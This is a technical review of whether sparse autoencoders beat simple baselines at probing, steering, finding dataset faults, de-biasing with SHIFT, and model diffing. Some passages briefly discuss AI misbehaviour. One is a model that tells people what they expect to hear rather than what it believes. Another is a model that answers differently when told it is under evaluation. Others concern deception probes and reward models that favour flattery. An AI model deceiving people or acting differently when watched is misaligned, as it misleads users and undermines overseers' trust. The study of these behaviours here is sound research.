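Kantamneni and colleagues collected datasets of texts, each labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some questions are easy, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline made a newspaper's front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

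To build each SAE probe, they first calculated the difference between every latent's average value on the "yes" texts and on the "no" texts in the training data. They then kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and trained a linear probe on only those latents' values. A person can read through 16 latents fairly easily, but using 128 gives better accuracy.

The five baselines started from the full activations. They were logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, a method that labels each text according to its nearest neighbours, a collection of decision trees, and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings.

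Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. If they had instead trained probes on many SAEs and reported the best one on the test data, some of the wins would have been luck. The practitioner trains all five baselines, picks the one with the best validation score, and records its test score, then repeats this with SAE probes added to the collection. The benefit of SAEs is the second test score minus the first, which can be negative. For example, if the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02.

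With balanced data and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because a linear probe trained on plenty of good data leaves little room for improvement. The team expected SAEs to do better with poor data, since an SAE has already learned fairly meaningful concepts from unlabelled text, so they made the data worse in four ways.

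| Condition | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts in another language, with altered names, or from a harder version of the task (8 datasets) | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

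In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score dropped to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so it tracked something closer to an English phrase than to the concept in its label.

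They also tried a version of an approach Marks favours, in which someone reads the latents' labels and discards those that look irrelevant. A language model ranked eight latents by relevance for each of three shifted tasks. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant latents were probably not the main problem.

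The design may have put SAEs at a disadvantage, because all the main tests used layer 20, where the baselines did best. If the model represents some concept more cleanly at another layer, using the wrong layer probably reduces the performance of a probe limited to 16 latents more than that of one that can combine thousands of numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might help only a little with probing. Still, improvements in dictionaries don't seem to be changing the result. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance.

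### Promising results that disappeared

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology-related task. Their probes used each latent's highest value across all tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

But the SAE probes now had the whole text to work with, while their rivals still had only the last token. The Anthropic team had given its baseline the whole text too, by taking the highest value of each number in the raw activations. This works badly, because a single number in the activations usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote a better baseline, which learns both where in the text to look and what to look for:

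score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the learned vector q sets each token's weight, and v is the probe direction. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the comparison included this baseline and each side could use either the last token or the whole text.

The same thing happened when the team used SAEs to look for faults in datasets. They write that their own early conclusions in favour of SAEs did not hold up against proper baselines. The admission is useful because they were careful researchers looking for an SAE success, and they still needed a second attempt at the baseline to see that they didn't have one.

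SAEs have failed to beat linear probes overall at detecting concepts that people can label. They win on a few datasets, but nobody has shown how to tell in advance which ones, and a linear probe takes almost no effort to try.

### How AxBench works

AxBench does for steering what the 113 datasets did for detection. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested about a dozen methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. Potts is one of the co-authors. The benchmark covers both detection and steering, and it works as follows:

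1. The team sampled 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. Every concept therefore comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it.
2. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions that work the concept in. The model under test supplied 72 normal responses. Together these are the training data for methods that need labels.
3. The detection test uses new texts, including traps in which a related word appears in a different sense.
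4. In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions for each concept, and a method has to make it bring in the concept. The team tried the steering methods at 14 strengths, picked the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.
5. An LLM judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f).

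The three ratings combine into their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a response that repeats "bridge" forty times might get 2 for the concept and 0 for the other two, so it scores 0. The rule is sensible because a steering method can always force a concept into the text by pushing hard enough, but doing so ruins everything else.

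The prompting baseline puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before each task. The difference-in-means method computes the steering direction as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA and LoReFT are finetuning methods that train a small number of extra parameters instead of the whole model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

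| Method | Uses labelled examples? | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT finetuning | Yes | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA finetuning | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
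| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |

Latents chosen by their published labels did poorly at detection, but when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to search the whole dictionary, they found latents that did nearly as well as a linear probe. The dictionary often contained a suitable latent with the wrong label. Even so, these latents did only marginally better than a classifier that counts words, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

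At steering, the latents that best detected a concept did slightly worse than those chosen by label, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, did worse than either. A baseline that is strong for one task may therefore be poor for another. Someone who compared SAEs only with linear probes could report a steering success, even though prompting beat the label-chosen latents on 94.5% of concepts (counting a tie as half a win).

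The gap also widened with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE's scores hardly changed. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better, and both of these are small by current standards.

AxBench could mislead in two ways. Its concepts come from SAE labels, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAE's low score. If a latent labeled "legal terms" really responds to semicolons, steering with it will look like a failure even if it does exactly what it should. The benchmark also leaves out jailbreaks, which Wu and colleagues mention as a weakness of prompting and finetuning and as one reason to want other ways of controlling a model. The instructions in AxBench are harmless and nobody tries to undo the steering, so it can't show whether a steered model resists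 such attempts better than a prompted one.

### Choosing latents by their effects

The first reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), addresses the finding that good detectors steer badly. It distinguishes latents that mainly track the model's input from latents that mainly affect its output. In Gemma 2, the first kind is common in early layers and the second in late layers, and few latents do both.

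Their example of the first kind is a latent that is active on the word "primary". Steering with it weakly had no effect, but steering strongly made the model produce "school school school", as if the previous word were "primary". A latent of the second kind, related to hair, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

To tell them apart, they first project the latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 words the latent should promote. Then they raise the latent strongly while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the most favoured of those 20 words. If it ranks r-th in a vocabulary of V words and has probability p, the latent's output score is essentially

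(1 − r/V) × p.

The hair latent scores 0.81 and the "primary" latent scores about 0.000005. The calculation takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled examples, so it keeps the main advantage of SAEs.

Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on the 9B model and averaged only over latents above a certain output score.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
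| SAE rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Much of the improvement did not come from their filter. At layer 31, three quarters of it appeared in the unfiltered rerun. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. If so, the other methods might also have scored higher in a rerun, but their scores come from the original paper.

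The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts. In a random sample of latents, even the threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The filter is good at identifying latents that won't steer, but it doesn't supply replacements, so a user has no latent to steer with for a concept that failed. Prompts are available for all 500 concepts. Even on the latents that passed, SAEs reached only about half of prompting's score.

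### Choosing latents with labelled data

Later replies use labels to choose latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents active in most posts with a given tag and in few without it, and renamed each latent after its tag. They dropped rare tags and any latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches.

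With these latents and names, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA and matched it on several forums. Wu and colleagues had reported a far lower figure for SAEs. The output score contributed only modestly, so most of the improvement seems to come from better matches between latents and names. That supports the suspicion that bad labels had held SAEs back.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the concepts changed. Stack Exchange tags are simple, familiar topics, while the labels in AxBench are often odd and narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran prompting on their tags, and its score clearly rose too, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. They didn't retrain LoRA on the tags, and if it gained as much as prompting did, SAEs would fall behind it again. The comparison with difference in means has the same problem, since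 that method could have used the same tagged posts.

Prompting stayed ahead overall, but the gap in the rating for including the concept had mostly closed, so the SAE's remaining deficit comes largely from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt that it is much use in products. They also say prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow prompts. That objection is reasonable when judging what SAEs have learned, but for someone who just wants to change a model's output, that training is the reason to use a prompt.

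*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared single latents with difference in means on more practical tasks. To find a latent for mathematical reasoning, Xie gave the model the same problems with and without eight worked examples before them, and looked for latents that were among the most active only when the examples were present. Steering at constant strength made the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie gradually reduced the strength over the first few words.

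On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 22.4% |
| Instruction added | 44.4% |
| The word "to" added | 51.6% |
| One SAE latent | 52.2% |
| The word "First" added | 58.2% |
| Difference in means | 58.7% |
| Eight worked examples | 69.7% |

On most of the other combinations of dataset and model, the SAE latent beat difference in means. But each latent behaved almost exactly like one extra word in the prompt, and the worked examples beat every other method on every dataset. Xie used those same examples to find the latent, so anyone who has them could leave them in the prompt and get the better result.

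Results on formatting tasks were mixed. A latent got the model to answer in capitals 81.6% of the time, against 70.1% for prompting and 65.5% for difference in means. For lowercase, the best latent (92.2%) also beat prompting (80.0%) but not difference in means (95.6%). For JSON, a structured data format, the latent did much worse, at 43.9% against 97.6%. Xie found no usable latent for including a particular word. The prompt was a single untuned sentence and each result comes from one run, so the win on capitals would need repeating against a better prompt.

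The most recent entry, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026), gives SAEs their best result against other steering directions. Liu, Wang and Zou noticed that an SAE often splits one concept among several similar latents, and that the usual statistical rankings miss some of them. Their method adds the neighbours of highly ranked latents, with less weight for the more distant ones, and combines them all into one direction.

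The baselines for the SAE method were difference in means and a linear probe, both built from the same kind of contrasting examples. In making Llama 2 7B less toxic, difference in means succeeded 67.9% of the time, the probe 71.4%, and the best SAE variant 85.3%. All eight SAE variants beat both baselines on this task, on Gemma 2 2B as well as Llama. On a task with conflicting knowledge, the best SAE variant and difference in means performed almost equally on Gemma. The main comparison doesn't include prompting.

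### What the replies restore

These replies show that SAE latents can steer. Wu and colleagues' figure for SAEs underestimated what the dictionaries contain, partly because the latents were poorly named and poorly selected.

But the case for SAEs has changed. SAEs were originally attractive because a researcher could look up a concept in the dictionary and steer with it, without collecting any examples. Of the replies, only the one by Arad and colleagues still works this way. The others need tagged posts, worked examples or contrasting outputs, and a researcher who has those can calculate a difference in means in seconds. SAEs should therefore be compared with simple directions that use the same data, as Liu and colleagues did. Their results suggest a different use for SAEs, which is cleaning up a direction that comes from labelled data. This may turn out to be a good use, but it gives up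 some of the interpretability, since Liu and colleagues worked with sets of 100 to 1,500 latents, too many to take in at a glance.

SAEs have failed at steering towards concepts that can be put into words, because prompting still works much better and uses fewer resources. Formatting has no overall winner, because the better method varies by format. Liu and colleagues' combined latents have not yet been tested against a good prompt.

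### Finding misleading cues in datasets

SAEs seem well suited to finding spurious cues that a classifier can learn from its training data. A researcher lists the latents that differ most between the two classes and reads their labels to check whether any are unrelated to what the classifier is meant to detect.

The DeepMind team found the latent for question marks in its harmful-intent data this way. Smith and colleagues also found other formatting differences, such as texts that ended in brackets. They point out that the SAE doesn't have to come from the model that will use the data. Because the fault is in the texts, a researcher could run a dataset through Gemma 2 with its published SAEs before training a larger model on it. This avoids most of the work, since the SAEs already exist.

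Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar faults using an SAE, then checked whether they could have found them without one. One fault was in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then trained an ordinary linear probe on the dataset and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens with the highest scores were punctuation marks, which revealed the fault just as well.

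The other was in CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often disagreed with the official labels. When the team read those sentences, they found that the latent was often right. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted the official label in 25% of cases. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement in a similar check with native speakers. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences.

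The SAE's one advantage was on sentences with wrong labels, where its single latent agreed with the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on correctly labelled ones. It may still be the better tool for finding suspicious labels to check by hand.

SAEs have two practical advantages here, which Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. First, websites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and example texts for published latents, so a search takes minutes. The labels can mislead, though, and one latent that identified Italian places almost perfectly was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Second, an SAE separates the differences between two classes into many latents, while a linear probe gives one direction in which the strongest cue may hide the others.

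The comparison gives the baseline an unfair advantage. In both cases the team had already found the fault with an SAE before trying the linear probe, so they knew what to look for. A column of punctuation marks is easier to interpret if you already suspect that punctuation is the problem. A fair test would plant several faults in datasets and give them to people who don't know what the faults are, with half the people using an SAE and half using a linear probe.

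Such a test should also include methods that take less work than SAEs or linear probes. A script that counts characters in each class would have exposed the question marks in DeepMind's data immediately. A language model that reads fifty texts from each class might notice them too. Nobody ran these comparisons on the faults that SAEs had found. On the evidence so far, SAEs and linear probes are tied at finding misleading cues, since SAEs found real faults quickly and linear probes could find the same ones.

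### Removing a known cue with SHIFT

Finding a cue is only half of the job, because somebody then has to stop the classifier from using it. SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, does this by switching off latents. Their test used Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. In the training data, a person's gender perfectly predicted whether they were a nurse or a professor. In the test data, gender and profession were unrelated. SHIFT works in four steps:

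1. Calculate which latents have the largest effect on the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person inspect those latents and decide which are irrelevant to the task, in this case the ones about gender.
3. Set these latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the same biased data with the latents switched off.

The classifier was a linear probe on a very small language model, Pythia 70M. It was right about 63% of the time before SHIFT and 93% afterwards, which matches the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data.

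The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* examines how much of this de-biasing needed an SAE. It notes that 10 of the 55 latents SHIFT removed came from the very beginning of the model, where the activations represent individual words and little else. It then tests a simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the remaining text.

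| Classifier | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 latents off, no further training | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 word-level latents off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents off | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier does worst, such as male nurses. The 10 word-level latents had more effect on this group than the other 45 combined. Deleting words, which takes a short list and no SAE, reached about 93%, as did the full version of SHIFT.

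The comparison is slightly uneven. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, clearly less than SHIFT with its extra training. It caught up with the probe at layer 1, but anyone using word deletion can choose the layer. On a different model, a probe that used only the initial word representations, before any later processing, reached 92.7% after deletion. The task seems to require hardly any of a language model's processing, let alone an SAE.

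Marks accepted the result, and it made him less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder task. But he still thinks SHIFT is one of the few methods that can remove a known cue without data that isolates it. The only other one he knew of was the concept bottleneck network, a model built to make decisions through a set of named concepts, which is arguably an interpretability method too.

He also expects more value from solving this kind of problem than from discovery. He estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest comes from overseeing how a model thinks when no data isolates that thinking. His example is a model that might be telling people either what it believes is correct or what it expects them to believe is correct. If people can't recognise the cases in which the two answers differ,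 they can't collect training data that would separate them.

This is a good argument for trying SHIFT on such a problem, where word deletion would be useless because no list of words marks an answer as flattery. But the argument assumes that the SAE has separate latents for the two kinds of answer and that a person can tell from the examples which is which. Bias in Bios gives little reason to believe either, since so much of SHIFT's effect there came from latents for individual words. Other simple methods could also do more than delete words. For example, if a cue shows in the text, a language model could rewrite each text without it.

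SHIFT therefore ties with the simple methods on Bias in Bios and is untested on the problems Marks has in mind. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* mentions follow-up studies with promising results on more complex datasets, but describes these settings as fairly artificial too. It proposes using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, or to make a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) less likely to favor flattery. In both cases the unwanted cue would depend on meaning rather than particular words, so beating the simple methods would be much stronger evidence that SHIFT is useful.

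## LLM-written summaries as an alternative for describing how models and texts differ

The question marks in DeepMind's data were a difference between two groups of texts. Researchers can compare two models in the same way, by giving both the same prompts and looking for differences in their answers. This form of model diffing fits Peng and colleagues' description of what SAEs are good for, since nobody has to name a concept beforehand. The obvious alternative to using an SAE is to have a language model read the answers and describe how they differ.

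Two papers compared these approaches and got different results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) found that an SAE revealed larger differences at lower cost. Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a better LLM pipeline did about as well as an SAE. Nanda co-authored both papers, so this isn't a dispute between supporters and opponents of SAEs.

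### How the two pipelines work

The SAE pipeline of Jiang and colleagues uses a language model as a *reader*, which doesn't have to be the model that wrote the texts.

1. The reader processes each text, and the SAE converts its activations at every token into latent values.
2. For each latent, a script keeps the highest value on any token. Every text now has one long list of numbers, most of them zero, and each number has a label in plain language.
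3. The script counts how many texts in each group activate a latent at all, and subtracts one share from the other.
4. A language model writes fresh labels for up to 200 latents with the largest differences, using examples from the texts at hand.
5. A language model merges overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response ends with an offer of further help".

Suppose a latent for tables is active in 300 of model A's 1,000 answers and 120 of model B's. The difference is 18 percentage points. To find what is unique to one model among many, the script subtracts the highest share among the other models from that model's share. If the other models' shares are 12%, 20% and 25%, the difference for model A is 5 points.

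The LLM pipeline takes pairs of answers as input. Jiang and colleagues adapted it from VibeCheck, a method by Lisa Dunlap, one of their co-authors.

1. A language model sees a prompt with both answers and lists the differences between them.
2. It does this for every prompt, which produces a long list of differences in free wording.
3. In one version, a language model summarises the list in batches and then combines the summaries. In another, an algorithm sorts the differences into ten clusters by meaning, and a language model describes each cluster from its five most typical members.

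Both pipelines end in sentences written by a language model, but the SAE pipeline counts the same fixed concepts in every text. The LLM pipeline describes each pair of answers separately, so descriptions that mean the same thing have to be matched later. Jiang and colleagues think the LLM pipeline loses information here.

The SAE pipeline also treats the compared models as black boxes. It uses the reader's internals, but only the outputs of the models under study. The usual argument for interpretability, that a model's internals can reveal what its outputs don't show, therefore doesn't apply.

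### Larger differences for fewer tokens

The reader was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its SAE, which Goodfire trained on a million chatbot conversations, has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 had labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the writing and judging in both pipelines.

Jiang and colleagues began with groups of texts whose differences they knew. They used film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot answers in various tones, such as casual or sarcastic. GPT-5 compared the SAE's top five latents with the true difference and gave 1 point for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The SAE averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. As a baseline, the team gave both groups of texts to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence on the main difference. Its answers averaged 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones. The paper reports the baseline's scores only in an appendix, but they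 show that asking a good model is enough when two groups differ in one obvious way and fit into a prompt.

In the harder main experiments, the team looked for what set each of three recent models (Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro) apart from nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. They also compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model it was finetuned from, and tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answers to 2,000 coding problems when told that it was under evaluation or in deployment. An LLM judge then checked every response for every hypothesised property, and the score was the difference in frequency between the target and its closest rival. On average, hypotheses from the SAE had larger differences than those from either LLM pipeline.

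The largest difference in each list gives a closer result:

| Comparison | SAE | LLM with summaries | LLM with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine others | 46.3 points | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Deployment prompt and no prompt | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
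| Evaluation prompt and no prompt | 23.4 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

The clustering pipeline nearly matched the SAE in four of the six comparisons. For Grok-4, both found its habit of ending with an invitation to continue the conversation. The SAE did much better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it detected eager openings such as "Of course!", and on LLaVA-Next.

The averages need careful interpretation because hypotheses can overlap and large differences can be trivial. Two of the SAE's four hypotheses about Grok-4 describe closely related habits, offering more help and asking for more details, and their differences of 46.3 and 45.6 points both raise the average. The SAE's list for the evaluation prompt includes starting a problem statement with the word "The", at 18.8 points, and using certain punctuation marks, at 15.5. However, the SAE also found corrupted special characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, a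 difference of 35.4 points that appears in neither LLM list.

Jiang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of responses for which at least one hypothesis applied only to the target model. The SAE's coverage was better with many models, but similar or slightly worse with two. They conclude that LLMs remain useful for simple comparisons and whenever cost isn't a constraint.

The SAE's most dependable advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. In the comparisons with many models, its pipeline used 3.5 million tokens, against 25.3 million and 27.5 million for the LLM pipelines. The SAE pipeline processes each answer once and can reuse the result, while an LLM has to reread everything for each new target. The saving was only about twofold in the comparison of two models, LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, which took 0.7 million tokens with the SAE and 1.3 or 1.7 million without it. The paper reports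 these savings as 2 to 8 times lower cost, but it counts tokens, and a token may cost more in one model than in another. The figure also leaves out the training of the SAE, which Goodfire had already paid for.

The same reuse helped the team trace changes across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Later models gave more nuanced explanations, and from GPT-4.1 on they often offered personalised follow-ups.

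### Planted correlations

Jiang and colleagues also searched for pairs of properties that occur together within one collection, such as a language and a style. They scored each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j))

Here P(i) is the share of texts with latent i, and P(i, j) is the share with both latents. The score is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, all 10 contain emojis, and so do 10 other texts. The score is ln(0.01 / (0.01 × 0.02)) / (−ln 0.01), or about 0.85. A pair can therefore score highly even if only 1% of the texts have both latents. The team kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

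They planted ten texts with an odd combination of properties among 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts were Croatian texts full of emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The SAE pipeline recovered the planted correlations. The baseline was a language model that read all 1,000 texts at once and named up to ten correlations. Its success depended on the order of the texts, even with randomness in its answers switched off.

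In a larger test, the language model read 10,000 texts in ten batches of 1,000. The table gives the number of batches in which it found each planted correlation.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
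| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A single batch is unreliable. But at 0.5% and above, every planted correlation turned up in at least one batch, so a user who pooled the ten lists would have had the correlation among up to 100 suggestions. A user would have to read through the SAE's output too. The team counted a success when relevant pairs, which they identified by keywords such as "croatian" and "emoji", appeared among the high-scoring candidates. A user who didn't know what the team had planted would have to find those pairs without the keywords.

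Even so, this is the SAE's best result on quality. Counting across a whole collection suits the task, and a model that reads 1,000 texts at once can easily overlook two of them. The natural next baseline would have a cheap language model tag the topics and style of each text and a script count the pairs. Jiang and colleagues didn't include this baseline.

The advantage also depends on having a large dictionary. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with about 65,000 latents recovered some planted correlations amid a lot of noise. An SAE with about 16,000 latents recovered none and had no latent whose label mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic".

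On real data, the team found a strange correlation in the dataset used to finetune the open model Tulu 3. Latents for maths and lists in the prompts were correlated with latents for hope in the answers, because many maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially on problems with several parts and a named or unnamed character, and sometimes on coding questions. The LLM baseline did not find the correlation. A script that counts repeated phrases would probably have found the phrase, but the SAE also showed which kinds of prompt it appeared with.

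### Clustering and retrieval

For clustering and retrieval, the main alternatives were *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings take little compute, but their individual numbers have no labels, so a user can't easily compare texts by tone alone. With an SAE, the user can keep the latents whose labels concern tone and drop the rest.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they dealt with the past, present or future. The SAE separated each property better than ordinary embeddings or embeddings that accept an instruction, both of which mostly grouped by topic. On 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, the SAE grouped answers by style of reasoning, such as those that use "First" and "Then", while the embeddings grouped them by content, such as money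 or time. However, neither SAEs nor embeddings recovered the known categories of sentiment and emotion in two collections of tweets. A language model could also label each solution's style directly, but the team didn't use that as a baseline.

In the retrieval test, each query described a property that the relevant texts display but don't mention. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned texts about loops, while the SAE returned repetitive texts. The team wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts, and an LLM judge decided which texts were relevant. The strongest baseline used a language model to write example phrases for each query, then searched for texts with similar embeddings. The scores below are mean average precision, which would be 1 if every relevant text ranked above every irrelevant one.

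| Collection | Embeddings with LLM-written phrases | SAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| Mixed web and reference texts | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE did better than the baseline on chat answers, reasoning traces and stories, worse on chat prompts, and about the same on the other two collections. Results varied far more between individual queries. The SAE scored 0.810 to the baseline's 0.235 on prompts that mix languages, but 0.110 to 0.719 on requests for a story. Neither method was consistently better. Combining them gave the best results on five of the six collections, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Showing that the SAE caused this improvement would require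 checking whether adding a second, different embedding to the baseline helps as much.

### A stronger LLM pipeline

Kempf and colleagues kept the basic design of both pipelines but changed several details. In the LLM pipeline, they replaced the models' names in each difference with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" would fall into the same cluster. They used a clustering algorithm that set the number of clusters itself, rather than fixing it at ten. They then counted how many differences in each cluster pointed to each model, and dropped any cluster in which less than 65% pointed to the same one.

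They also improved the SAE pipeline, without changing the reader or the SAE itself. The reader now received the prompt along with the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. They raised the number of SAE hypotheses from 10 to 40 to match the LLM pipeline's output, and had a language model rewrite all hypotheses in the same style.

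Both pipelines generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. For each prompt, an LLM judge was given a hypothesis and both models' answers in random order, and picked the answer that showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. The judge wasn't told which model the hypothesis referred to.

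### Frequency and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues had scored a hypothesis by a single number, the difference between two frequencies. Kempf and colleagues split this into two. Let n be the number of test prompts, C the number on which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis predicts, and W the number on which it picks the other model. The frequency f and the accuracy a are then

f = (C + W) / n

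a = C / (C + W)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how often the hypothesis points to the right model when it does. The earlier score, written in the same terms, is C/n − W/n. From the definitions, C/n = f × a and W/n = f × (1 − a), so

C/n − W/n = f × a − f × (1 − a) = f(2a − 1).

Jiang and colleagues' judge rated each answer separately, but this hardly affects the argument, because a pair adds nothing to the difference in frequency if both answers have a property or neither does.

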